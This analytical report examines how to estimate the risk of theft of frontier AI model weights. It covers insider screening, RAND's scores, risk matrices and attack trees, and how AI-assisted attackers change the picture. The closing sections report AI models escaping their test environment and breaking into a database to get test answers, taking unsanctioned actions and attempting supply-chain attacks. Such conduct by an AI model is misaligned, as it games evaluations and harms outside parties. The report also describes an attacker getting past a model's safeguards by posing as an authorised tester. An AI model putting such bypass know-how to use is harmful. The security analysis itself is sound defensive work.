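Nobody has published a trial of such training, and the experiments on phishing suggest it would help little. Employees who know the playground story may still not recognise a recruiter who poses as a journalist or a head-hunter. Warnings probably help more by telling people where to report an odd conversation. The Tesla attack failed because one employee reported it, and employees will make few such reports if their company treats them as an embarrassment.

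### Whether to screen foreign nationals

Mint reports that several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security risk and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, makes a similar argument about foreign nationals in general. According to Mint, she says they could reveal a company's research plans and partners without stealing a model.

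The most persuasive argument for screening is about coercion. *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), a report by the American news site Axios, warns of employees whose authoritarian home countries pressure them into spying. A government has much more power over an engineer whose family lives under its rule, because it can threaten them.

Opponents first object that such screening is discriminatory. US law generally forbids employers to choose staff by national origin, with narrow exceptions for national security. Opponents also point to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. *MIT Technology Review* found in 2021 that nearly 90 percent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted by then, though some cases were still open.

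Labs would also lose people they need. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Suspicion alone can drive people away. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 61 percent had thought about leaving the country.

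Nationality is also a poor predictor. A lab with 3,000 citizens and 2,000 foreign nationals can expect 3.5 thieves if one in 2,000 citizens and one in 1,000 foreigners would steal. If it replaces every foreigner with a citizen, it can still expect 2.5, and it will have dismissed 1,998 honest people to remove two dishonest ones. These rates are invented, and nobody has shown that foreigners are twice as likely to steal.

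Screening by citizenship would have missed several of the people in these cases. Abouammo and Montes were US citizens, and Montes had also passed the government's vetting. The North Korean workers claimed to be Americans and had documents to match, so strict identity checks would have been far more useful against them.

The coercion argument still has some force for the few people who can access the weights. A lab could ask all of them, whatever their nationality, about debts, outside business and relatives whom somebody might threaten. It could also promise to help employees who report a threat. These measures would catch more kinds of risk than a nationality rule and exclude far fewer people.

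### Who is missing from the record

The known cases include only insiders whom somebody noticed. Ding pitched a company in public, Coinbase's thieves sent a ransom note, and KnowBe4's new engineer set off an alarm almost immediately. An employee who copies a few files for an intelligence service and keeps working as usual is much harder to notice.

As a result, the record probably overstates the share of insiders who work for criminals and understates the share who work for governments. Suppose ten insiders sell data to extortionists and ten sell it to a foreign intelligence service, and companies discover nine of the first group and one of the second. Nine of the ten publicly known cases would then involve extortionists, even though the two groups were the same size.

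Figures on nationality have a similar bias, because investigators find more cases among the people they watch most closely. If they examine Chinese employees twice as often as others, they will catch them twice as often, even if everyone steals at the same rate.

Randy Watt, who runs a firm that sells security assessments, told reporters after Alfozan's arrest that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". That would mean companies catch about one insider in seven. He could be right, but he gave no evidence, and his firm benefits if people believe him.

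Failed bribes are also missing, since a company rarely announces that its staff turned one down. Labs could fill part of this gap by pooling the approaches their employees report. The reports wouldn't show how many people accepted, but they would give a minimum for how often attackers try and a much better idea of what they offer.

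## From single scores to the chance of theft

Even a complete record of attempted bribes would improve only one row of the matrix, and no row gives the chance that an attacker steals the weights. A theft usually takes several steps, and each cell covers only one step. The attacker may also have other ways in, and other attackers may be trying too.

### Multiplying three scores

Suppose a criminal syndicate (OC3) tricks an employee into giving up a login, uses it to reach more powerful accounts and then finds a poorly protected copy of the weights. RAND scores these steps 5, 5 and 3. The obvious way to combine the scores is to turn each one back into a percentage and multiply the percentages.

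| Value taken from each band | Deception (5) | Wider access (5) | Less protected copy (3) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 80% | 40% | 26% |
| Midpoint | 90% | 90% | 50% | 41% |
| Highest | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |

The calculation gives the syndicate about a 41 percent chance of success, with a range of 26 to 60 percent given the width of the bands. A chain with two top scores and a middling one therefore probably fails more often than it works. This result is a useful correction for anyone who reads a 5 as near-certain theft, but the calculation is unsound.

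### What is wrong with the product

Multiplying works only if each number is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. But RAND defines an attacker's ability to exploit a weakness to include the ability to carry out other attacks that have to come first. The syndicate's 5 for wider access therefore already covers getting in, so multiplying it by the score for deception counts the break-in twice.

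The error is bigger for weaker attackers. An amateur scores 3 for deception and 2 for widening access. The midpoints for those scores are 50 and 30 percent, so the product is 15 percent. But if the 30 percent already includes getting in, it is the chance of completing both steps, and the product is half as large as it should be. By the same logic, the syndicate's chance of reaching the poorly protected copy is the range for that row's score, 40 to 60 percent.

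RAND mentions the earlier attacks only as an example, though. Some experts may have assumed that the attacker was already inside, while others didn't. The published scores could mix the two, and readers can't separate them.

Even exact percentages for each step wouldn't be enough to calculate the chance of theft, because it also depends on whether the steps tend to fail together. Suppose deception fails in 10 percent of operations, widening access fails in 10 percent, and finding a copy fails in 50 percent. If no operation fails at more than one step, 70 percent of operations fail and 30 percent succeed. If deception and widening access fail only in operations that would have found no copy anyway, 50 percent succeed.

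Failures probably tend to coincide, since a company that is careless about passwords is often careless about backups too. Suppose half of all companies are lax and half are careful, and an attack has two steps. Each step works 90 percent of the time against a lax company and 10 percent of the time against a careful one. Each step then works half the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives the attack a 25 percent chance of success. The true chance is 41 percent, because nearly all the successes happen at lax companies, where both steps usually work.

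A chain of OC3 scores may also combine an outside gang's skill at deception with an insider's access, although few real attackers have both.

### When one route fails

An attacker whose first plan fails may have another. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, combines techniques in three ways. AND means the attacker needs all of them. OR means any one is enough and the attacker can try them all. CHOICE means any one is enough but the attacker can try only one.

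An attacker might have two chains, one with a 40 percent chance of success and one with a 25 percent chance. If the chains are independent and the attacker can try both, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.40 + 0.25 − 0.40 × 0.25, or 55 percent. If the attacker can try only one, the chance is at most 40 percent.

Most real operations probably fall between these cases, because a failed attempt may alert the lab. If the lab shuts the attacker out after half of the first chain's failures, the overall chance of theft is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.25, or 47.5 percent. A quick response therefore reduces the advantage of having many routes, even if it doesn't make any single route harder.

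Shared weaknesses also make backup routes less valuable. If either of the two steps at the lax and careful companies were enough on its own, assuming independence would give a 75 percent chance of success. The true figure is 59 percent, because a careful company usually stops both. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the chance of success when an attacker needs every step, and overestimates it when any one step is enough.

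### Ten attempts at 10 percent

RAND's scores are for a single operation. Ten independent operations, each with a 10 percent chance of success, would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. But the operations may not be independent, because their success may depend partly on a fixed property of the target, such as whether it has a forgotten copy of the weights. The table shows three situations in which the average chance per operation is 10 percent.

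| How targets differ | 1 attempt on one target | 10 attempts on the same target | 50 attempts on the same target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every target falls 10% of the time | 10% | 65% | Over 99% |
| Half are immune, half fall 20% of the time | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| One in ten always falls, the rest are immune | 10% | 10% | 10% |

All three situations would get the same score of 1. The difference between them disappears if the attacker makes one attempt on each of ten unrelated targets, because the chance of success is then 65 percent in every case. Persistence therefore helps an attacker who would accept any lab's model more than one who wants a particular lab's model.

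Operations by different groups are not independent either. Gangs buy stolen logins from the same sellers and use the same tools, so one password reset or patch can stop several of them. Both attackers and the lab may also learn from a failed operation.

Labs also share weaknesses with each other. Suppose five labs each have a 10 percent chance of losing their weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one lab loses them and a one in 100,000 chance that all five do. If the whole risk comes from one piece of software that all five use, both chances are 10 percent. Such shared weaknesses are a real concern because the supply-chain attacks of 2026 hit tools and a data supplier that several AI companies shared. A policymaker who assumes the risks are independent could badly underestimate the chance of losing several frontier models at once.

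### What the rows leave out

The most important thing missing from the matrix is probably detection and response. Suppose a lab has a 2 percent chance of noticing an intruder on any given day. An intruder who needs seven weeks, about as long as the Russian group spent inside Microsoft before it was caught in January 2024, has a 37 percent chance of going unnoticed. If the lab raises its daily chance to 10 percent, the intruder's chance falls below 1 percent. A lab could make that improvement without changing how easily an attacker gets in.

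No row covers getting the files out of the lab, so any estimate of the chance of theft needs a separate number for that stage. The files are large enough to give the lab some chance of noticing. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models how compression affects the time needed to get them out and the chance of detection.

The matrix also doesn't show how often anyone tries. Some invented numbers illustrate why this matters:

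| Attackers in one year | Chance per operation | Score | Chance of at least one success, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 amateurs | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 20 syndicates | 5% | 1 | 64% |
| 1 state | 65% | 4 | 65% |

A lab in this position would face about the same risk from each group, although only the state has a score above 1. Real counts of attempts are very hard to find. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, but that figure covers all their targets, and nobody outside such an agency knows how many were aimed at companies like AI labs.

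The scores only partly account for deterrence. They reflect how willing an attacker is to use a given route, assuming the attacker wants the weights. If the threat of sanctions persuaded a government to cut its operations against a lab from four a year to two, the expected number of thefts would halve, but every score could stay the same.

Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign power working in secret. But RAND warns that a lab will have a much harder time defending itself if its home country's intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil.

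Finally, the matrix doesn't measure harm. A gang that wants a ransom might never run the model, while a hostile state might use it for years. Someone who publishes the weights gives them to everybody, so later thefts of the same model add little harm. Two routes with equal scores can therefore deserve very different amounts of attention, depending on who uses them.

### Cox's case against risk matrices

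Adding harm to a likelihood table usually produces a risk matrix, in which people rate how often something happens and how bad it is, then read off a priority such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these tables and found four limitations:

- Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10 percent.
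- They can give the higher rating to the smaller risk.
- Their categories are not a sound basis for dividing a budget between defences.
- The ratings depend on subjective judgement, so two users can rate the same risks in opposite ways.

The ranking errors are the least obvious of these. A simple matrix might call a chance above 50 percent high and damage above $50 million high. It would then rate a risk as low priority if neither is high and medium priority if only one is.

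| Risk | Chance | Damage | Priority | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $40 million | Low | $16 million |
| B | 60% | $10 million | Medium | $6 million |
| C | 10% | $60 million | Medium | $6 million |

The matrix ranks A last, although A's expected loss is more than twice that of either of the others. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix from an American military standard misranks environmental hazards, such as fuel leaks, in the same way.

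Such errors are most serious when frequent events do little damage and rare ones do a lot. Cox found that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", because its rankings are less accurate than random ones. This pattern is quite common, according to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the paper. It probably holds for the theft of model weights too, because amateurs try often but would mostly struggle to exploit a stolen model, while top-priority state operations are rare but could do enormous harm.

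Part of this criticism does not apply to RAND's matrix. It rates only the chance of success, not the harm, so a higher score within a column means a higher chance, if the scores are right. Its bands also have numerical limits, which leave less room for interpretation than words like "likely". But a security team would reintroduce the ranking errors Cox describes if it multiplied the scores by a rating for harm, or coloured the cells red, amber and green to reflect both chance and harm.

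The objection about budgets fully applies. Suppose a lab can spend $1 million on lowering either one route's score from 5 to 4 or another's from 3 to 2. The scores don't show which would prevent more thefts, because that depends on how often attackers use each route, what they could use instead and how far the chance falls within the bands.

### The case for rough tables

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's points but argues that most of them apply only to people who use a matrix by itself. He says a matrix keeps a workshop on track and starts discussions that are sometimes more useful than the ratings. He adds that any risk in the top ten needs attention, and it hardly matters whether it ranks third or fourth. Talbot promotes his own risk-assessment software in the article, so he has an interest in the method, but his point about keeping workshops on track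 seems plausible.

He also advises defining every risk by its consequence, asset, source and event, because people can't agree on the likelihood of something as vague as "compromise of sensitive information". Each of RAND's cells has an asset (the weights), a source (the tier) and an event (the route), and lacks only the consequence.

A list of estimated dollar losses can rank any two risks, though the ranking may be wrong. Talbot therefore goes too far when he writes that no tool can reliably compare more than a small share of risks. Numbers also make disagreements easier to find. Two experts who both choose "medium" may never discover that one means 25 percent and the other 55 percent.

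Cox had already rejected the argument that a rough matrix at least draws attention to the worst problems. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, he calls this assumption "not necessarily justified", because it fails when more likely events are less harmful. His objection is convincing when a table is used to choose priorities, but weaker when it is used as an agenda for discussion, since a wrong entry can still lead to a good argument about why it is wrong.

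Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out that simple scoring models can do better than intuition, provided someone checks their predictions against reality. Nobody can yet check predictions for the theft of weights as a whole, but a lab can check them for single steps by hiring testers to attack its own systems and comparing their success rate with the scores.

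### Attack trees

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top, the things that would achieve it on the next level, and the things that would make each of those possible below that. AND and OR connections show whether the attacker needs all the items on a branch or only one. The security researcher Bruce Schneier popularised the method in 1999.

For weights, the goal at the top might be to get a complete copy out of the lab. That requires access to a copy AND a way to remove it without being stopped. Access could come from a bribed employee OR from an intruder who has gained wider access. An analyst can assign a probability to each lowest item and then work upwards, multiplying the probabilities at each AND and calculating the probability that at least one alternative succeeds at each OR.

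The tree improves on a matrix mainly by showing where branches meet. If every branch requires the attacker to remove the files, halving the chance of success at that step halves the chance of theft, but blocking one of several ways to get a login may barely change the chance of theft.

SaferAI decided against attack trees for its own models because a tree describes a particular network, and SaferAI wanted results that held for many. It also found that data are sparse at that level of detail, and that asking experts for every number a tree needs might be impossible. These objections are strong for a policymaker who wants one estimate for the whole industry, but weaker for a lab studying itself, since it has a particular network and can measure some of the numbers.

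### Bayesian networks

Unlike a basic attack tree, a Bayesian network has a natural place for shared causes, such as carelessness that weakens all of a company's defenses. It is a diagram of uncertain facts connected by arrows, and the probability of each fact depends on the facts whose arrows lead to it.

The example of the lax and careful companies can be drawn as a small network, with arrows from one fact, whether the company is lax, to each of the two steps. Before the attack, the company has a 50 percent chance of being lax. If the attacker's first step works, that chance rises to 90 percent, and the chance that the second step works rises from 50 to 82 percent. Multiplying the first step's 50 percent chance by 82 percent gives the correct 41 percent chance that both work. Defenders can also use this calculation to judge how much more worried to be about the next step once they learn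 that one has succeeded.

The arrows also reduce the number of probabilities to estimate. Ten steps that can each succeed or fail have 1,024 possible combinations, which take 1,023 probabilities to describe without any assumptions. If each step depends only on the one before it, 19 are enough. If the attack also stops at the first failure, ten are enough. But if an arrow is wrongly left out, the network will treat related weaknesses as independent and still give an answer that looks precise.

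### SaferAI's nine models

SaferAI's models are the most developed of those that use RAND's tiers. They cover nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs (OC1) to espionage by a major state (OC5). Each model estimates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. In an invented example, if 20 gangs each make five attempts a year, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of causing $2 million in damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year.

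To estimate an attack's chance of success, SaferAI divides the attack into up to 14 stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do. The stages include removing data, which is missing from RAND's matrix. For each stage, experts estimate the chance of success given that the previous stage succeeded, so SaferAI can multiply the estimates to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Readers can't do this with RAND's numbers because RAND didn't ask for conditional chances.

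*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general procedure, which also tracks uncertainty. Experts give ranges, and SaferAI fits a curve to each range. For quantities such as damage, the average of the curve is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If damage could range from $1 million to $15 million and is most likely $2 million, the average is $4 million, twice the most likely value. Multiplying everyone's best guesses would therefore give an answer that is too low.

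A computer then draws a value from every curve, multiplies the values and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. All the values in a draw come from the same expert, so that a pessimist's estimates stay together. The result is a range of possible losses instead of a single figure.

The inputs are much weaker than the mathematics. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI changes the risk, and nine accepted. They covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had an AI model play five imaginary experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups covered, the AI's probability estimates were close to the humans', but its estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70 percent lower.

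The starting figures for attacks without AI came from past incidents and published statistics, with one expert reviewing each model. This evidence has the same gap as the evidence for RAND's scores, because failed attacks mostly go unreported. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four inputs could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of 16.

The models' structure causes other problems. Every stage either succeeds or fails, so an intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts the same as one who leaves none. An attacker may need to widen access five times, but the expert has to give a single number for all five. The models don't include defenders' reactions in any detail. SaferAI also left out many connections to limit the number of questions, so the network can't show how success at one stage should change the estimate for another. SaferAI advises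 against using the exact figures for decisions and suggests that they are better for comparisons.

| Method | What someone has to supply | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood matrix | A score for each route and tier | Listing routes and spotting large gaps | Scores can't be combined |
| Risk matrix | Ratings for frequency and harm | Starting a discussion | Can rank risks in the wrong order |
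| Attack tree | The lab's layout and a chance for each step | Finding stages that every attacker must pass | Needs detailed data and often assumes independence |
| Bayesian network | Conditional chances and the links between them | Handling shared weaknesses and new evidence | A missing link gives false precision |
| SaferAI's models | Attackers, attempts, conditional chances and damage | Comparing whole scenarios | Few experts and multiplying errors |

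None of SaferAI's nine scenarios is about stealing model weights. A lab could build a modest version for weight theft by choosing three attack chains and dividing each into four stages: getting in, widening access, reaching the weights and removing them. Splitting OC3 into syndicates and insiders would make six kinds of attacker. The lab would then have 72 conditional chances to estimate, one for each kind of attacker at each stage of each chain, compared with 190 cells in RAND's matrix.

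Suppose the answers for a syndicate on one chain are 90, 80, 60 and 30 percent. The syndicate then has a 43 percent chance of reaching the weights and a 13 percent chance of stealing them by that chain. Halving the last number would halve the risk of theft from this chain, whereas stopping a third of the break-ins would lower it only to about 9 percent. The 30 percent would be the hardest number to estimate, because no confirmed theft shows how often an intruder who has reached a frontier model's weights manages to remove them.

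## Updating the ranking when attackers use AI

RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, before AI models could carry out most of an intrusion by themselves. In December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). By that standard, RAND's matrix is probably out of date too.

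### Raise the scores or redraw the tiers

A team can keep RAND's five attacker tiers and raise the score of each attack route that AI makes easier. Or it can redefine the tiers by what people can do with AI tools, so that a beginner with a good model moves up a tier.

Keeping the tiers as they are is simpler than changing them, because RAND defines them mostly by people, time and money. An OC2 attacker is still one capable person with several weeks and $10,000, who now spends some of that money on a model. Readers can then compare the old and new tables to see which routes became easier. If OC2 came to mean a stronger attacker, an AI company's existing promise to meet SL2 would change in meaning even though its wording stayed the same.

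But the tiers also mention expertise, and that part is now outdated. RAND defines its amateur as having "limited expertise". Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports an FBI warning that one free AI tool lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. Raising scores also stops working at the top of the scale. Twenty routes already have a 5 for OC5 and can't go higher, so the columns will look more alike as weaker attackers catch up.

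By a rough calculation that counts only labour, AI as capable as that used in a 2025 espionage campaign might lift an amateur by a whole tier and a professional by less than one. AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work in that campaign. Taken literally, that estimate means each person's labour goes five to ten times as far. An amateur's 0.02 person-years become equivalent to 0.1 to 0.2, more than the 0.08 that a lone professional has without AI. The professional's 0.08 become equivalent to 0.4 to 0.8, still far below the syndicate's 3.

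The best compromise is probably to keep the tiers, date every score and list for each tier which AI models the attacker can use. A major state may have a frontier model without safeguards, while a hobbyist may have only models that anyone can download.

### What the tests measured

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

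In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished six of ten runs. Ten runs each are too few to show much about the difference between the versions. If the two were equally good and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, the newer version would still lead by at least this much about 18 percent of the time. The newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten runs.

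AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

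These figures are less certain than they look, because only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI relied on experts' guesses for the length of many tasks. A doubling time also can't be converted into a feasibility score without knowing whether the tasks that models have just learned are the ones that used to stop attackers.

The most striking result came in December, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The paper describes a better-protected simulated network in which the designers deliberately left no way in. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the models had to take control of the Windows systems in the research section. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security gives the times and costs.

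| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve this test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts don't prove that a model will almost always succeed, since one that succeeds 78 percent of the time would have a 5 percent chance of that result.

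The models also had several advantages that a real attacker might lack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error let them start further inside the network than intended, although without login credentials. Automated protection was running, but no human or AI team responded to alarms. One important Windows security feature was off. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies now use.

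AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because larger budgets and better tools could help the models further, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. That is a fair description for this network, but the result is much weaker evidence of what the models can do in a network with a competent security team. However, RAND asked its experts about an average tech company with basic security, and the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be safer than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

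### What attackers did with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Knutsson, in *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine*, writes that Claude looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected credentials and sorted stolen data by value, while people stepped in only a few times. A few of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes invented credentials or mistook public data for secrets. A state already has skilled staff, so the main gain was probably saved labour.

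ARTEX, the tool in the FBI's warning, gave similar abilities to a much wider group. Its developer released it in July 2026 for security testing. It directs AI agents that run entirely on outside models. The developer withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies kept circulating. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that the security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted the ARTEX control panel.

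Unusually, reports on some ARTEX campaigns count the attempts. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that one group tried to get into more than 2,250 customer environments through the software provider ConnectWise, and that investigators found it had compromised at least 162, or about 7 percent. A Chinese espionage group attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or under 5 percent. This second rate is very uncertain, because The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* puts that group's total at about 140 breaches in 11 days.

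Both groups spread their effort over many targets, so an attacker who spent weeks on one company should do better. Even so, these low shares are a useful check on the simulations. The victims were also often easy to breach. International Business Times Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that the South Korean financial institutions among them lacked multifactor authentication. It also says that the FBI's widely quoted figure of under three hours from first targeting to privileged access describes the fastest cases.

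### Which routes gain most

| Route | What AI adds | What someone has measured | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Faster discovery and exploitation | Success in simulations and vendors' tests | How often a lone attacker gets a working zero-day |
| Social engineering and credentials | Cheap tailored messages, quick searches for exposed keys | Click rates on AI-written emails | Success with fake voices and video against a lab |
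| Supply chain | Help finding weak suppliers and sorting stolen credentials | Attacks in simulations, one large campaign | Success against a chosen lab |
| Insiders | Help choosing whom to approach | Nothing comparable | Nearly everything |

AI helps most with attacks that exploit software flaws, and the evidence is also best for these attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, reports that the model averaged 100 percent success on tasks about finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On avoiding detection, the two models scored 52 and 51 percent. Finding a way in has therefore become easier, but staying hidden has not. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

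AI should also help amateurs exploit old flaws. A model that can adapt a rough tool removes much of the difference between the amateur's score of 3 and the professional's 4, so raising the amateur to 4 seems reasonable. This is an inference from what the models can do, since nobody has published a trial with real amateurs.

For social engineering, AI mostly makes tailored messages cheap to produce, as the field trial by Czybik and colleagues showed. Fake video may matter more in future. The Vanguard USA relays Amazon's report that attackers used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. A lab's help desk makes similar checks before it resets a login, but the exchange attacks don't establish how often deepfakes would succeed there. Syndicates and states already score 5 for social engineering, so only the scores of the two lowest tiers can rise.

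Amazon also found attackers who used stolen AI service keys to run the AI that searched for more keys. An amateur's $1,000 budget limits such an attacker much less than it appears to.

The supply-chain scores should rise more slowly. A model can sort stolen credentials faster than a person, but even if that doubled the amateur's chance of using them in time, the overall chance in the earlier invented example would rise only from 4.5 to 9 percent, which still scores a 1. AI helps even less with altered hardware, because someone still has to make it and get it into the building.

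AI probably helps least with recruiting an insider and gaining physical access. A model could search public profiles for people with debts or grievances and draft a friendly first message. But it can't make a $10,000 bribe attractive to a researcher with millions in stock, or stop that researcher from reporting it. The row on getting an agent hired may change sooner than the row on bribery, since fake video could help a false candidate pass remote interviews.

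### What holds attackers back

Developers restrict what their models will do. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made eight would still have a 51 percent chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. Refusals therefore work much better when the company also monitors accounts and cuts off people who keep asking. The Chinese campaign of 2025 got past Claude's safeguards partly by presenting the attack as authorised security testing.

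Restrictions also don't cover models that people can download. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attackers' ARTEX systems mostly ran on Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek. In its 2026 comparison, AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The NCSC expects open models with cyber skills comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. Restrictions on the best models therefore delay attackers by months rather than years.

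Defenders can use the same tools to strengthen systems, detect intruders and respond to them. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said the British government was finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. But finding a flaw protects only people who install the patch. When a defender finds a zero-day and the vendor fixes it, the flaw moves from the zero-day row to the row for old flaws, where amateurs do best. A lab that patches within hours gains from this, but the median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days and could end up worse off.

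A faster attack also gives the lab less time to detect it. A lab with a 10 percent chance per day of noticing an intruder would miss nine out of ten who needed only a day. AI agents tend to be noisy, as the FBI says of ARTEX, so the chance per day should be higher against them. But noticing them helps only if a person or an automatic system reacts within hours.

### Re-scoring zero-days for a lone professional

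RAND gives a lone professional (OC2) a score of 2 for individual zero-days. That score is easier to update when split into three conditions: the attacker finds a usable flaw in the company's software, exploits it without being stopped, and gets access that leads towards the weights. The percentages below are invented, and each applies only if the earlier conditions hold.

| Situation | Finds a flaw | Isn't stopped | Leads towards the weights | Overall | Score |
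|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50% | 70% | 80% | 28% | 2 |
| AI helps with finding | 80% | 70% | 80% | 45% | 3 |
| AI always finds a flaw | 100% | 70% | 80% | 56% | 3 |
| AI also helps avoid defences | 100% | 90% | 80% | 72% | 4 |

With these numbers, no improvement in finding flaws is enough by itself to justify a 4. Different starting figures would change that, but the example shows why tests without active defenders are better evidence for a 3 than for a 4.

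A move to 3 would require a test with a model that a lone professional can get, either an open model or a commercial one with its safeguards on. The testers would choose current software of the kind companies use. The attacker would have to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in well over half of the attempts, within several weeks and a $10,000 budget. A move to 4 would require similar success on realistic networks where a security team responds to alarms. Several confirmed cases of one-person operations using their own zero-days would strengthen the argument for either move, because they would show that the test results hold in real attacks.

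Some of this evidence exists. Fortune (2026) reports that in an internal test GPT-6 Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack. Cost isn't much of an obstacle, since $10,000 would pay for about 59 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest network, though that test wasn't specifically about zero-days. But OpenAI ran the internal test with far more resources than a lone professional has, and the models AISI tested had no safeguards. The ARTEX cases seem to involve overlooked systems and missing basic protections more than zero-days.

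A 2 near the top of its band therefore still fits for December 2026. A table meant to guide spending through 2027 should probably use a 3, because open models may catch up during that year and a lab needs time to change its defences. Nothing published supports a 4. Using a 3 shrinks the gap between old flaws and zero-days for this attacker from two points to one. Installing updates still comes first, but limiting what an intruder can reach becomes more urgent. The team should also write down what would trigger the next review, such as an open model solving AISI's hardest network.

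### When the attacker is the lab's own AI

RAND's tiers include only human attackers, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an attack that no person had ordered. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, without their usual guardrails. The models left their isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face that held answers to the test.

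Other models have behaved in similar ways. AISI disclosed that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. It also found in September that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. None of these accounts describes an agent stealing a lab's weights.

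An attack's place in the ranking depends on who directs the agent. If an employee uses a model to copy the model's own weights for a foreign government, a danger Transformer's article raises, the employee is the attacker and the case belongs in OC3. If an outsider tricks a lab's agent into running malicious code, the agent is the attack route, and RAND already has a row for that. Only an agent that acts without an attacker directing it needs a new column.

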